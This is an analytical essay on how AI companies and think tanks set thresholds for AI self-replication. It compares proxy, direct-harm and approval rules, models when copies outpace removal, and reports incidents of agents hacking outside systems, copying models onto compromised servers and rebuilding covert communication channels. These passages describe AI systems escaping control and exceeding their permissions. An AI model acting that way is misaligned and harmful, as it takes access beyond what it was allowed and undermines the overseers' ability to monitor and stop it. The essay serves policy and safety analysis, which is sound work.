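Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The last is the closest to the direct-harm reading. It covers systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and can work alone and in secret well enough to commit sabotage that would irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. A system can meet this threshold without copying itself or leaving the company's servers. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour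 by people or AI systems. This monitoring might catch an attempted escape, but the policy has no threshold for the ability to escape.

The research threshold is more relevant to large dangers than the five tasks of 2023, but harder to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but warned that this was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it liked. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the new research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year. The second condition would not be met if AI did much of the work but other sources of progress ran out, leaving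 the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### OpenAI separates the two readings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) set a much higher threshold for replication than Anthropic had. It rated models from low to critical in four categories, one of which was "model autonomy". A model that could rent a cloud server or complete a small freelance job rated only medium. To reach critical, a model had to do one of three things with little or no human help: "profitably survive and replicate in the wild", steal its own weights despite existing security, or carry out AI research. If a model still rated critical after OpenAI had added safeguards, the company could not develop it further.

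OpenAI's explanation contains both the direct-harm reading and the proxy reading. For the first, it warned that "controlling the model would be very difficult" if it could replicate and survive, and that the model might adapt to attempts to shut it down. For the second, it added that such a model could probably form and pursue plans in many fields, from running commands on a computer to organising work on a freelance website. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI described its risk categories as the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, which also fits the proxy reading.

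OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, appeared in April 2025 and divided model autonomy into three parts:

- **AI self-improvement** became a Tracked Category, with set thresholds and safeguards that OpenAI must have in place when a model crosses them.
- **Long-range autonomy** became a Research Category, which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. It means carrying out a long series of actions without human direction, and is close to general agentic competence.
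- **Autonomous replication and adaptation** also became a Research Category. OpenAI defined it as surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown, obtaining resources and committing illegal acts that together cause severe harm.

OpenAI put the two readings of replication in separate categories. It listed long-range autonomy on its own, so replication no longer had to serve as a proxy for it, and its new definition of replication included severe harm.

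The definition also excludes replication that relies on an ability OpenAI tracks separately. Palisade's agents and Guan and colleagues' worm had to hack each new machine, so they would fall under cybersecurity. That leaves a population of copies that funds itself through work or fraud, which no experiment has yet produced.

OpenAI said it made the change because the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were "not yet sufficiently mature". A Tracked Category has to meet five criteria. The ability must have a plausible path to causing harm, and tests must be able to measure the ability closely. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be impossible to cause in the same way with older tools, and it must be either immediate or beyond remedy.

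OpenAI did not say which criteria replication failed. Two likely candidates are measurement, because no test covers self-sustaining replication as a whole, and the last criterion, because a growing population of copies might do its damage slowly enough for people to respond.

OpenAI kept a requirement to prevent escape under cybersecurity. It warned that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get around the systems that confine and monitor it, which could undermine the company's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". It therefore required safeguards against misaligned models before any large-scale internal use of a model with high hacking ability. This requirement addresses a direct harm, but that harm is escape, which doesn't require a model to copy itself.

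Reactions to the 2025 version were mixed, partly because some coverage presented replication as an addition, although the earlier framework had already included it at the level that would halt development. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) lists replication among several "new" research categories, and Fortune (2025) reported that some people welcomed a stronger emphasis on it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi strongly disliked the move and cited RepliBench, published that week, as evidence that models were already close to replicating. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes other parts of the document but approves of the Research Categories.

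In 2026 a different threshold became urgent, one for cyber dangers that a rule about copying would not have covered. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into outside systems during a test, several experts said the models appeared to have reached the critical level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). OpenAI had pledged to halt development at that level until it had better controls. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and was preparing another version of the framework.

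OpenAI now also has legal reasons to address the risk of models escaping. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations, lists loss of control as a separate risk alongside cybersecurity, weapons and harmful manipulation. The EU code of practice, one of the texts the framework addresses, names self-replication as a possible cause of loss of control.

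### Google DeepMind's autonomy level

Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models for "self-proliferation" in early 2024, and in May it included an autonomy level in its first Frontier Safety Framework. A model would reach that level if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain additional copies on rented hardware. This is close to self-sustaining replication, which fits the view that replication is a harm in itself, but a worm running on hacked machines would not have qualified because the definition specified rented hardware.

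The second version, in February 2025, had no such level. It kept thresholds for AI research and added others for deceptive alignment, which concern whether a model can reason and hide well enough to undermine human control. The first framework had already listed AI research separately from autonomy, so replication had not simply been a proxy for research ability. The deception thresholds are the closer replacement, since they cover loss of control in general, including by a model that never leaves Google's servers.

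### Whether the companies moved the line as their models approached it

Live in the Future makes the accusation in its strongest form, that "the guardrails came down in near-perfect lockstep with the capabilities going up". The site argues that the companies had a commercial motive, because the improvements that let a model replicate are the same ones that make it valuable. The dates only partly support the accusation:

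| Date | What the company did | Test results around that time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic makes replication in the laboratory a trigger for ASL-3 | ARC Evals' agents complete only four of 12 tasks |
| December 2023 | OpenAI rates survival and replication outside the laboratory as critical | The same results, in their final version |
| October 2024 | Anthropic turns the trigger into a checkpoint | Two months before Pan and colleagues announce working copies |
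| February 2025 | Google DeepMind drops its autonomy level | Two months after that announcement |
| April 2025 | OpenAI moves replication to a Research Category | The best model in RepliBench scores above 50% on 15 of 20 task families |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's rewrite removes the checkpoint | Claude Opus 4.6 comes out, and later succeeds in 81% of Palisade's runs |

Success rates in Palisade's experiment rose over 12 months from 6%, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, to 81%. The site claims that Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed their rules during the same period, but both companies had made their most important changes by May 2025, and only the removal of the checkpoint falls within the 12 months. The site also assumes a success rate of about 40% in late 2025, whereas Palisade measured 16% for Claude Opus 4.5.

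The evidence better supports a more careful version of the accusation. Pan and colleagues found that some models may have been able to replicate by June 2024, so the ability was within reach when Anthropic demoted it. Leading models would probably also have comfortably crossed Anthropic's original threshold by late 2025. A curve through METR's 50% and 80% time horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, gives a success rate of about 29% on an eight-hour task, the longest that Anthropic's 2023 test allowed. At that rate, the model would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. This is a rough estimate, because METR used different tasks and the model was OpenAI's.

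The same estimate supports Anthropic's defence that the threshold was too low. Passing a test that nearly every leading coding model passes is a poor reason to stop training a model. Anthropic's models also now have ASL-3 protections because of the risk that they could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and version 3.4 commits the company to maintaining or improving those protections. Restoring the 2023 trigger would therefore change little.

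If replication was a proxy, the argument that better measures have replaced it is mostly convincing. Thresholds for automated research and sabotage are closer to the dangers that people used replication to detect. But Anthropic has had trouble applying the research threshold, which is a real drawback. A company can dispute whether a model could replace its researchers for longer than it can dispute whether a model has copied itself to other machines.

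The reply largely fails if the copies themselves are the danger. A model's ability to do AI research is little evidence of whether its copies could survive outside, and Qwen3.6-27B copied itself onto hacked servers though it was nowhere near able to replace a research staff. A more basic problem is that a company's thresholds apply to its own models, most of which are too large to run on hacked household devices and stay on guarded servers. The small open-weight models that Anthropic warned about in October 2026 come largely from other developers, whom its policy does not bind.

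The companies could still have set a threshold for the more serious kind of replication in their own models. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, and its first guess at a definition included replication in the real world. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define each level's tests in advance, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. Real-world replication is not among the thresholds in versions 2.0, 2.2 or 3.4 of its policy. OpenAI had such a threshold from the start, but changed its rules so that reaching it could no longer stop development. It can reverse this, since the 2025 framework allows it to make replication a Tracked Category once the threat is better understood.

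## Where each reading draws the line

To be enforceable, a limit on replication has to specify what testers measure, what result crosses the line, how large the safety margin is, who must comply, and what they must then do. The red-line statements leave most of this open, and the AI companies have since weakened or removed the thresholds in which they tried to settle it. Each reading leads to a different rule:

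| | Proxy rule | Direct-harm rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Ability, in laboratory tasks | Whether copies in the real world would appear faster than people remove them | Whether each copy had permission |
| What crosses the line | A score well below the dangerous level | A population that could sustain itself | One unauthorised copy |
| Safety margin | Time to prepare | Pessimistic assumptions about defences | Permissions much narrower than safety requires |
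| Who must comply | Developers of the most capable models | Developers of any model that could run on captured machines, and companies that run networks | Everyone who runs agents |
| What must happen | More testing, then stronger protection | Containment before release, network security afterwards | Stop the copy, find out how it started, report it |

### How two think tanks choose thresholds

Two think-tank papers explain how to choose thresholds for dangerous abilities, and neither includes one for replication. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A tripwire is an ability that obliges a developer to have certain protections in place, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. Karnofsky wanted each tripwire to meet five criteria:

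- there is a plausible account of how the ability would lead to harm;
- the protections are hard enough to need preparation in advance;
- without them, there is a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion;
- the description is precise enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest test of the ability that anyone could in principle run;
- the ability might appear fairly soon.

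Karnofsky proposed six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for hacking, one for persuasion and one for automated AI research. He also considered autonomy, by which he meant ways for AI to build up significant resources without people involved, but he chose AI research as the tripwire in that area. He thought this tripwire might give early warning of research ability in other fields and indicate general skill at solving problems and coordinating work. ARC Evals had used replication for much the same purpose in 2023.

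Replication in a laboratory would fail the damage criterion, since a copy on a researcher's server harms nobody. Self-sustaining replication might meet it, but nobody has a good estimate of the damage. Karnofsky also considers how people would respond to early incidents. If AI made fraud easier, for example, banks might improve their detection before losses grew too large. The response to a worm on household devices would probably be slower, because many owners never update them.

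Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes thresholds as gates that people reach by ladders. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder consists of the actor's money, expertise, equipment and access, and an AI model can supply missing rungs. A gate's height represents how difficult the harm is to bring about, not how bad it would be. Musheno applies this framework to hacking, the life sciences, and nuclear and military systems, but not to replication.

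The comparison nevertheless suits the direct-harm reading, because defenders can raise a gate without changing the model. Musheno wants evaluators to identify which bottleneck a model removes and which obstacles remain. A criminal who already has a harness like the one Guan and colleagues wrote can use a small open-weight model instead of tailoring each attack by hand. An agent acting alone would also need to find its own hardware, so the same model could get the criminal to the gate but leave the agent well short of it.

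### A laboratory score with time to spare

The proxy rule has to trigger early enough for a developer to prepare. If ability grows at a steady exponential rate, the line should be at

dangerous level ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time).

Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as they have recently, and protections take six months to install, the line should be set at about 12.6 hours. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, estimated that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. A two-year margin would put the line at about 24 minutes, far below the 2 hours and 42 minutes that METR measured for a leading model in November 2025. A proxy rule with a generous margin would therefore apply to every leading model and could not distinguish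 among them.

The calculation uses time horizons because replication scores have no comparable trend, which is also a reason to replace the replication test. A regulator could write the rule so that the replication test lapses once a direct test of long, unsupervised work gives better warning. Until then, a model that passes the replication test but does badly on tests of its other abilities should be cleared.

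Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines are effective. One warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk. The participant was discussing automated AI research, but the warning applies to replication too. Testers can easily agree on whether a copy works, but producing a working copy is only loosely connected to general competence.

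### A line that moves with the defences

Under the direct-harm rule, the line lies where copies appear faster than people remove them. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, express this as a success rate. Let q be the chance that one agent's attempt to add more agents succeeds, κ the average number it adds when it does, and μ the share of existing agents lost in the time an attempt takes. If the agents work independently, their population grows when

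q > μ/κ.

Suppose that each success adds one copy, that each agent makes one attempt an hour, and that half of all copies survive for ten days, the median time companies take to detect an intrusion. The number of copies then grows if agents succeed more than about once in 350 attempts. If people removed half the copies within a day, agents would need to succeed more than about once in 35. The same model, succeeding once in 100 attempts, would therefore cross the line in the first case but not the second.

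To place a model on either side of the line, a tester therefore has to examine the model and estimate how many reachable machines could run it and how quickly people would remove it. Both figures may change after release. A cautious regulator would assume slow removal and plenty of suitable machines. For an open-weight model, the safety margin also has to allow for better harnesses people may write later.

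The rule also needs a definition of what to count. Crawley and Tanaka count active AI systems that can help add more, not machines, files or exact copies. A main agent and its helpers count as one if they act as one system. A different model counts if it joins the effort. The definition therefore covers the Qwen model that Claude installed on hacked servers, which the Beijing wording leaves out.

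Tests on a few agents may also miss the danger, because a large group can share discoveries and divide up the work. In Crawley and Tanaka's hypothetical example, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of its attempts and needs 20% to grow. Each doubling of the group reduces the remaining chance of failure by only about 2.4%, but a group of more than about 463 would still grow. They call this a toy theory and assume that larger groups are no easier to detect. They don't claim that any current population is near such a threshold.

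Crawley and Tanaka's practical point is stronger than the particular numbers. They propose that developers increase the number of agents gradually and measure how the group's hacking ability grows. OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once on a famous mathematics problem, but its published results on hacking by groups cover at most 16 agents.

This rule has to apply to more than the leading AI companies, because the model most likely to spread may be a small one that anyone can download. Its developer would need to test it before releasing the weights, and withhold them if copies seemed likely to spread faster than they could be removed. After release, stopping the spread falls mostly to network operators. According to *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026), internet providers could look for large files moving between devices that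 don't normally communicate, and quarantine the infected customers. Guan and colleagues suggest isolating parts of a network from each other, authenticating every machine before each connection, and adapting their own worm to find and fix weaknesses.

### Permissions and records

The approval rule requires no estimate of danger, but someone has to decide what counts as permission. Clymer and colleagues, who studied the Beijing red line on self-improvement, found that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". For copying, a workable rule would require permission from both the agent's operator and the target machine's owner, and would state how many copies the agent may make, where they may run and when they must stop.

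Operators would then need logs that the agent can't alter. CSIS recommends that government agencies require audit logs and incident reports when they buy advanced AI systems, but the recommendation doesn't mention copying. Clymer and colleagues want developers to detect agents that misuse the company's computers, for example by starting a training run nobody approved. The same monitoring could detect an unapproved copy.

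Researchers can also test whether agents respect permissions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* warns of agents that ignore resource quotas or instructions not to spread. It adds a scenario in which an automatic process periodically shuts down some of an agent's services to free up resources. An agent that restores them with extra copies may be keeping the service running as intended, or it may be resisting its operator. The approval rule can distinguish the two only if somebody has written down what the agent is allowed to do.

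Logs help only on machines that somebody supervises. They would record an unauthorised copy in a company's data centre, but probably not one on a hacked television box.

### Four test cases

The three rules clearly agree on only one of the following four cases:

| Case | Proxy rule | Direct-harm rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worm that runs on a small open-weight model | **Not crossed.** It passes the copying test, but direct tests find little general competence | **Crossed if copies outpace removal**, which is most likely on neglected devices | **Crossed.** The owners of the machines did not agree |
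| A highly capable model with well-guarded weights | **Crossed.** It has the abilities that the test is meant to detect | **Not crossed** while the guards hold | **Not crossed.** It has made no copy |
| An authorised agent that starts a thousand copies of itself | **Not crossed by the copying**, which may take one command | **Not crossed** while the operator can switch off every copy | **Not crossed**, if the permission covers a thousand |
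| An agent that pays for its own compute but never copies itself | **Crossed**, if the test includes earning money | **Not crossed.** There is no growing population | **Not crossed.** There is no copy to approve |

With the small worm, it matters who released it. Air and colleagues distinguish worms that people deploy on purpose from AI agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. The direct-harm rule treats the two alike, because the machines are infected either way. The approval rule does so only if it requires the machine owner's permission.

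A worm could cross the direct-harm line with little computing power. Stanciuc mentions Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly cheap Android TV boxes. An AI population of that size would have roughly the computing power of 40 high-end Nvidia H100 chips. It might do a lot of damage by disrupting the devices or attacking other networks, but it would not have the resources of a leading AI company.

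Under the direct-harm reading, the verdict on the guarded model depends on how good the guards are. METR's early-2026 study was fairly reassuring about rogue deployments, but Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes the study's warning that the risk could increase rapidly. The OpenAI incident disclosed in July gives some reason to take that warning seriously. CSIS cites a timeline in which OpenAI's agents were using shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks before they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but the agents rebuilt their communication channel within days.

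Guarding the weights doesn't prevent every kind of growth, either. Crawley and Tanaka point out that agents could steal access keys and use them to run more agents on an AI company's servers, or install open-weight models on hacked machines. The company could cancel the stolen keys once it noticed the theft, but it would have no control over the hacked machines.

A guarded model can also do harm that neither the direct-harm rule nor the approval rule covers. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude models got into other organisations' systems, but SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* reports that the company found no evidence that they tried to copy out their weights or deliberately escape. These runs would have complied with both rules because there were no copies to count or approve.

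The thousand authorised copies look harmless under all three rules, but they are a good reason to test at scale. In Crawley and Tanaka's made-up example, a thousand agents are well above the size at which a group could start to grow, and 16 are well below it. If the operator had tested only 16, it would not know whether the full group could break into other machines and expand without permission. The permission also needs to specify a number, because people may disagree about whether an agent told to "add capacity as needed" is allowed ten copies or a thousand.

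A replication test that only checks for a working copy on another machine would miss an agent that funds itself but hasn't made a copy. Karnofsky's category of autonomy covers this agent better because it concerns building up resources. The agent might still need a person to get it past identity checks. On the direct-harm reading, it is worth watching because it could pay for a copy later if it earns more than it spends.

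### What mistakes cost

A rule can fail by restricting a harmless system or by missing a dangerous one. Karnofsky's test for a costly protection is that it should prevent more expected damage than it costs, including the cost of delaying useful AI. If p is the chance that a model is dangerous, H the damage it would do and C the cost of a protection that would prevent all of it, the protection is worthwhile when

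p > C/H.

Under the proxy rule, a false alarm usually leads to more testing, which is fairly cheap. If testing costs 1% of the damage it could prevent, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1%. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, even a model that failed the careful replication test had a 1.8% chance of being dangerous, so it too should get more testing. If pausing development costs 30% of the damage, a pass on the careful test justifies a pause, because a model that passes has a 44% chance of being dangerous. Once most harmless models have learned to pass the test, that chance falls to 23%, which still justifies more testing but not a pause.

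Under the direct-harm rule, wrongly releasing a model is harder to reverse than wrongly withholding one. If a developer withholds a small model that turns out to be safe, users lose some months of benefit and the developer can release it later, but nobody can withdraw a released model that can sustain itself. This favours delay when the evidence is unclear, but not indefinitely, because small open-weight models are useful to people who can't afford large ones or don't want to send their data to a company. Some participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* worried that red lines set too early would hold back beneficial work.

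False alarms about network security do much less harm. Kimwolf spread without a language model, so securing cheap devices would be useful even if no AI worm ever appeared. A regulator could therefore ask for better device security on weak evidence and require stronger evidence before restricting the release of weights.

The approval rule easily leads to both kinds of mistake. Companies start and stop copies of software all day, and records are sometimes wrong. If a company's agents start 10,000 copies a day and the system wrongly flags 1% of them, staff must check 100 false alarms a day and may soon stop checking carefully. The company may also approve a dangerous copy because the request looks routine. The rule's advantage is that a developer can't easily argue with it. One former researcher at a leading AI company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy",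 a description that fits a rule against unauthorised copies particularly well.

### Drawing two lines

A regulator could adopt both the proxy and direct-harm rules. It could set one threshold for general competence, applied to the most capable models, and another for self-sustaining replication, applied to any model that could run on captured machines. Ordinary operating rules would then cover permission to copy, as they already do for other software.

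Clymer and colleagues offer a precedent from automated AI research. Their first threshold is when AI agents do most of a company's internal research and engineering. By then, the company should understand how its systems are trained and be able to detect agents misusing its computers. The second is when agents could quickly reach catastrophic abilities with little human help and less than 100 times the compute of a leading training run. By then, the company should promptly tell its government about new dangers and be able to stop both people and AI systems from stealing its software. Agents may reach the two thresholds at different times, and may never reach the second. Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so their paper shows how to assign different duties to different dangers, but not whether this works in practice.

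Separate lines would let a regulator replace the competence test without leaving small worms unrestricted. They would also put each duty on someone who can carry it out. A company with a guarded model can improve its monitoring, but it can't secure millions of television boxes. Internet providers can quarantine infected devices, though they aren't equipped to judge whether a model could replace a research team. No one would need to exaggerate a small model's general abilities to justify restricting it.

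The main drawback of two technical thresholds is that they are harder to communicate than a single rule such as "No AI system may copy itself." If both thresholds mention replication, a company could truthfully announce that its model had not crossed "the replication line" when it meant only the threshold for self-sustaining populations. Journalists could err in the other direction and report a laboratory copy as an escape. Governments would also have to negotiate two definitions, and the one that depends on defences might have to differ between countries or change from year to year.

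Better names would remove much of the confusion. The competence line could be named for long, unsupervised work, without mentioning replication, even if a copying task remained among its tests. "Replication" could then refer only to copies that can sustain themselves. Testers would still need a safe stand-in for that danger. A reasonable test would use an isolated network with realistic defences and a team of people trying to remove the copies, which none of the 2026 experiments included.

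Even if both lines were well named, hacking ability would need its own threshold, like the two on Karnofsky's list. The competence line would trigger more testing and protection for a guarded model, but it would not specify how much hacking ability is too much.
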